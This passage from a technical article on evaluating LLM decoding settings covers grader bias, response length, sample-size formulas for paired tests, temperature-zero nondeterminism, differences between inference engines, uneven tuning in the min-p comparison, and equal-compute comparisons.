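| Unfinished | 40 | 10 | −30 |

With the new setting, accuracy rises from 52% to 56%, but wrong answers rise from 18% to 29%. Among the questions the model attempts, the share it answers correctly falls from 74% to 66%. Because right answers rise by 4 percentage points and wrong answers by 11, the new setting is better only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than 4/11 (about 0.36) of the benefit from a right one. Questions with no answer need a separate table, because any specific answer to them is a fabrication.

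Unfinished replies need their own row because automatic graders can misclassify them. On GSM8K, La Rosa's grader fell back on the last number in a reply, so it marked gibberish containing a number as a wrong answer. On MMLU-Pro, similar gibberish usually counted as no answer. Recording whether each reply hit the token limit solves this.

A reply can also be unfinished because the token limit was too low. At a temperature of 0.7, two of the models in La Rosa's study hit the 1,024-token limit on 47% and 29% of their MMLU-Pro replies. With a higher limit, many of these replies would probably have reached an answer, right or wrong.

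### Length and graders

Shorter texts tend to have a higher share of supported claims. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for biographies of 183 people at several lengths, always with greedy decoding. Evidence supported 94.5% of the claims in biographies of about 100 words and 90.5% in those of about 500 words. A decoding rule that only made replies shorter could therefore raise the share of supported claims by up to four points while leaving out many true ones.

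Zhao and colleagues found little sign that early errors cause later ones. When they put a false statement in the first sentence, 91.2% of the claims in the rest of the biography were supported, compared with 90.8% without it. They conclude that longer replies are less precise mainly because the model runs out of facts it can state reliably. A tester should therefore request the same length under every setting, check the actual lengths, and report the number of supported claims alongside precision.

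The grader can also be biased towards some replies. FActScore, which Shi and colleagues used to compare 14 decoding rules, agreed with human judges on only 70% of claims in Zhao and colleagues' test. It checks each claim against a single Wikipedia page, so it rejected a true statement about a film's director because the page was about an actor in the film. A decoding rule that adds side details of this kind would score lower even if every detail was true. Zhao and colleagues' own grader, which also searches the web, agreed with the judges on 89% of claims.

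Even unbiased grading errors make real differences look smaller. If a grader misjudges 30% of claims at random, a true difference of 2 points shrinks to 0.8. Biased errors can produce a difference where none exists. Roig cites research that identified 12 biases in language models used as judges, and avoids the problem by having a program check answers against the database behind the documents. Where that isn't possible, people can check a sample of replies from each setting to see whether the grader's errors differ between settings.

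### How many questions a test needs

A model usually gives the same answer to most questions under two different decoding rules. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) explains that questions answered correctly under both settings, or incorrectly under both, don't show which setting is better.

Suppose that only the new setting is right on 6% of questions and only the old one on 4%. The results differ on 10% of questions, and the new setting is 2 points more accurate. If $d$ is the share of questions where the results differ and $\delta$ is the difference in accuracy, the number of questions needed is

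$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,(d - \delta^2)}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{7.85 \times 0.0996}{0.0004} \approx 1{,}950$$

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% when there is no real difference, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The next table repeats the calculation for other levels of agreement.

| Design | Questions needed to detect 2 points |
|---|---|
| Same questions, results differ on 5% | 970 |
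| Same questions, results differ on 10% | 1,950 |
| Same questions, results differ on 20% | 3,920 |
| Different questions for each setting, accuracy near 40% | 9,410 per setting |

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, compared 40 pairs of models and found that testing both models in a pair on the same questions cut the number of questions needed by a median factor of 2.15. Two settings of one model should often agree more than two different models do, which would make the reduction larger. Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut with standard sample-size calculators gives about half the number of questions needed, such as 515 instead of 1,028 in one example.

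Many popular tests are too small to detect a 2-point difference. If two decoding methods get different results on 10% of questions, the smallest difference that can be reliably detected is about 3 points with TruthfulQA's 817 questions and about 6 points with GPQA-Diamond's 198. A test that finds no significant difference may therefore have missed a useful one. The largest gain La Rosa reported from truncation on robust models was 3.3 points, but the 95% upper bound on the largest gain was 9.0 points.

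Running a sampled setting several times reduces the number of questions needed, because it averages out the luck of individual draws. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the formula

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{\delta^2}\left(\omega^2 + \frac{\sigma_A^2}{K_A} + \frac{\sigma_B^2}{K_B}\right)$$

Here $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions in the true difference between the settings, $\sigma^2$ is the variance between repeated answers to the same question, and $K$ is the number of runs. In the 10% example, suppose the old setting is greedy decoding and always gives the same answer to a given question, and 0.06 of the total variance of 0.10 comes from random draws under the new setting. Ten runs of the new setting would cut the number of questions needed from 1,950 to about 900.

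But the test would need about 9,900 answers instead of 3,900. Repeated runs are therefore most useful when questions are scarce. Wang (2025) found in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* that when comparing two models, variation between repeated answers usually exceeds variation between questions. On the 164 problems of HumanEval, comparing models on the same questions and averaging over runs cut the smallest statistically significant difference from 11 points to between 2 and 4.

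These formulas assume that the questions are independent. Questions about the same document are not independent, because a model that misreads the document may get them all wrong. On one reading test, Miller found that accounting for this made the standard error about three times as large. The test would then need about nine times as many questions to reach the same precision.

Miller also advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can change the score. A score measured at a temperature of 0 may be higher than the model would get in a product that samples at a temperature of 1.

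### Temperature zero is not fully repeatable

Thinking Machines Lab's 2025 *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a large Qwen3 model gave 80 different answers to the same request about the physicist Richard Feynman, sent 1,000 times at a temperature of zero. The most common answer appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the place of Feynman's birth, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Both are true, but the answers diverged further after that.

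The main cause is that servers process several requests together, and the size of this batch changes the order in which the chip adds numbers. Computers round after each addition, so the order can affect the result. For example, $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1. When two tokens are nearly tied, a tiny rounding difference can change which one greedy decoding selects, and every later token depends on that choice.

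Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, measured how much this affects scores by running greedy decoding on 12 combinations of chip type, number of chips and batch size. For one small reasoning model, the standard deviation of accuracy across these combinations was 9 points on the 2024 AIME, which has 30 problems, and 1 point on 500 easier mathematics problems. Using 32-bit instead of 16-bit arithmetic removed nearly all the variation. They recommend either a single greedy run in 32-bit arithmetic or many sampled runs with error bars.

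Thinking Machines Lab instead rewrote the calculations so that batch size no longer affected them, and all 1,000 texts then matched. The new calculations were slower. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26. According to *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026), this method makes results repeatable on one type of chip but not across types.

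Fabrication rates vary too. At a temperature of zero, one large Qwen3 model in Roig's study fabricated answers 24.0% of the time on one server and 21.6% on another with the same type of chip. Testers can check for such variation by running the old setting twice and comparing the results. If the two runs differ by 2 points, a 2-point gain from the new setting is weak evidence of improvement. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) similarly compares two samples from the same model.

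### Inference software changes scores

Masoudian and colleagues ran three small tuned models through five software packages on six tests, including TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. With greedy decoding, switching from the reference software to Ollama changed the Llama model's scores by an average of 5.5 points and Gemma's by only 1 point. LangChain changed the Llama scores by 4.9 points even though it ran the same model on the same engine as the reference. The researchers attribute this to how LangChain handled the prompt. Individual answers usually changed more than the scores did, because answers that became right partly offset those that became wrong.

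Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) tested larger models on six engines in *The Silent Hyperparameter*, also with greedy decoding. They prepared the prompts outside the engines so that every engine received the same ones. The table shows the gap in points between the highest- and lowest-scoring engines.

| Model | GSM8K (mathematics) | GPQA (science) | SimpleQA Verified (facts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.4 | 4.1 | 0.4 |
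| Llama 3.1 8B | 10.2 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.1 | 5.3 | 0.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 16.6 | 8.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 Thinking 30B | 0.4 | 3.5 | 1.4 |

Scores on short factual questions varied least, partly because they were too low to change much, with no model exceeding 29% on SimpleQA Verified. But even a 1.4-point variation is large compared with most effects of decoding on short factual answers.

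Roig's results for DeepSeek V3.1 show how software could distort a test of temperature. On NVIDIA chips, the model's fabrication rate rose from 6.4% to 8.4% with temperature. On AMD chips, it was 14.4% at temperatures of 0, 0.4 and 0.7. Roig suspects that different versions of the inference software vLLM caused the gap between the chips, which is several times larger than the effect of temperature.

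### Methods that get more tuning

A method tried at more settings has more chances to get a high score by luck, and this advantage can be larger than the effect being tested. Suppose ten settings are equally accurate and each score has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. On average, the best of the ten will score about 1.5 points above its true accuracy, while the best of two will score only about 0.6 points above. Choosing the best setting on one set of questions and measuring its accuracy on another removes this bias.

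The paper that introduced min-p, one of the highest-rated submissions to a leading machine learning conference, reported that min-p gave better results than other sampling rules. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) found that the tuning behind this evidence was uneven. In one evaluation, which used a language model as the judge, min-p was tried with about twice as many settings as top-p and ten times as many as plain temperature sampling.

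The choice of scores also favoured min-p. The published table gave the higher of two win rates for min-p (52.0% instead of 50.1%) and the lower of two for top-p (50.1% instead of 50.4%). Using the higher rate for both would reduce min-p's lead from 1.9 points to 1.6, and using the lower rate for both would reduce it to 0.1.

Schaeffer and colleagues then compared the rules on GSM8K with temperatures from 0 to 3 and six cutoffs for each truncation rule. They repeatedly drew equal numbers of settings for each rule and compared the best scores. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other rules. With a different prompt format, it scored higher on 2 of 12 models. These tests used school mathematics, so min-p could still help with factual questions, but the original evidence doesn't establish that it does.

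### Comparing at equal cost

A vote among 20 samples generates about 20 times as much text as one greedy answer, so a fair test should also compare the vote with other uses of the same computation, such as running a larger model. The computation for each token grows roughly in proportion to a model's number of parameters, so a 12-billion-parameter model needs about three times as much as a 4-billion-parameter one. The next table applies this estimate to the error rates that Tomov and colleagues measured on trivia questions.

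| Model and decoding rule | Relative computation | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, greedy | 1 | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 4B, vote among 20 | 20 | 63.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B, greedy | 3 | 41.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B, vote among 20 | 60 | 41.6% |

One greedy answer from the larger model takes less than a sixth of the computation of a vote among the smaller model's answers, and it is right far more often. But extra samples can help more when a program can choose well among them. Song and colleagues found that smaller models could match or beat GPT-4-Turbo when a program selected the best of several samples.

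Extra samples also raise the cost by a smaller proportion when the input is long. With a 10,000-token document and 100-token answers, one answer involves 10,100 tokens and 20 answers involve 12,000, if the server processes the document only once. If each output token costs five times as much as an input token, the 20 answers cost about 1.9 times as much as one.
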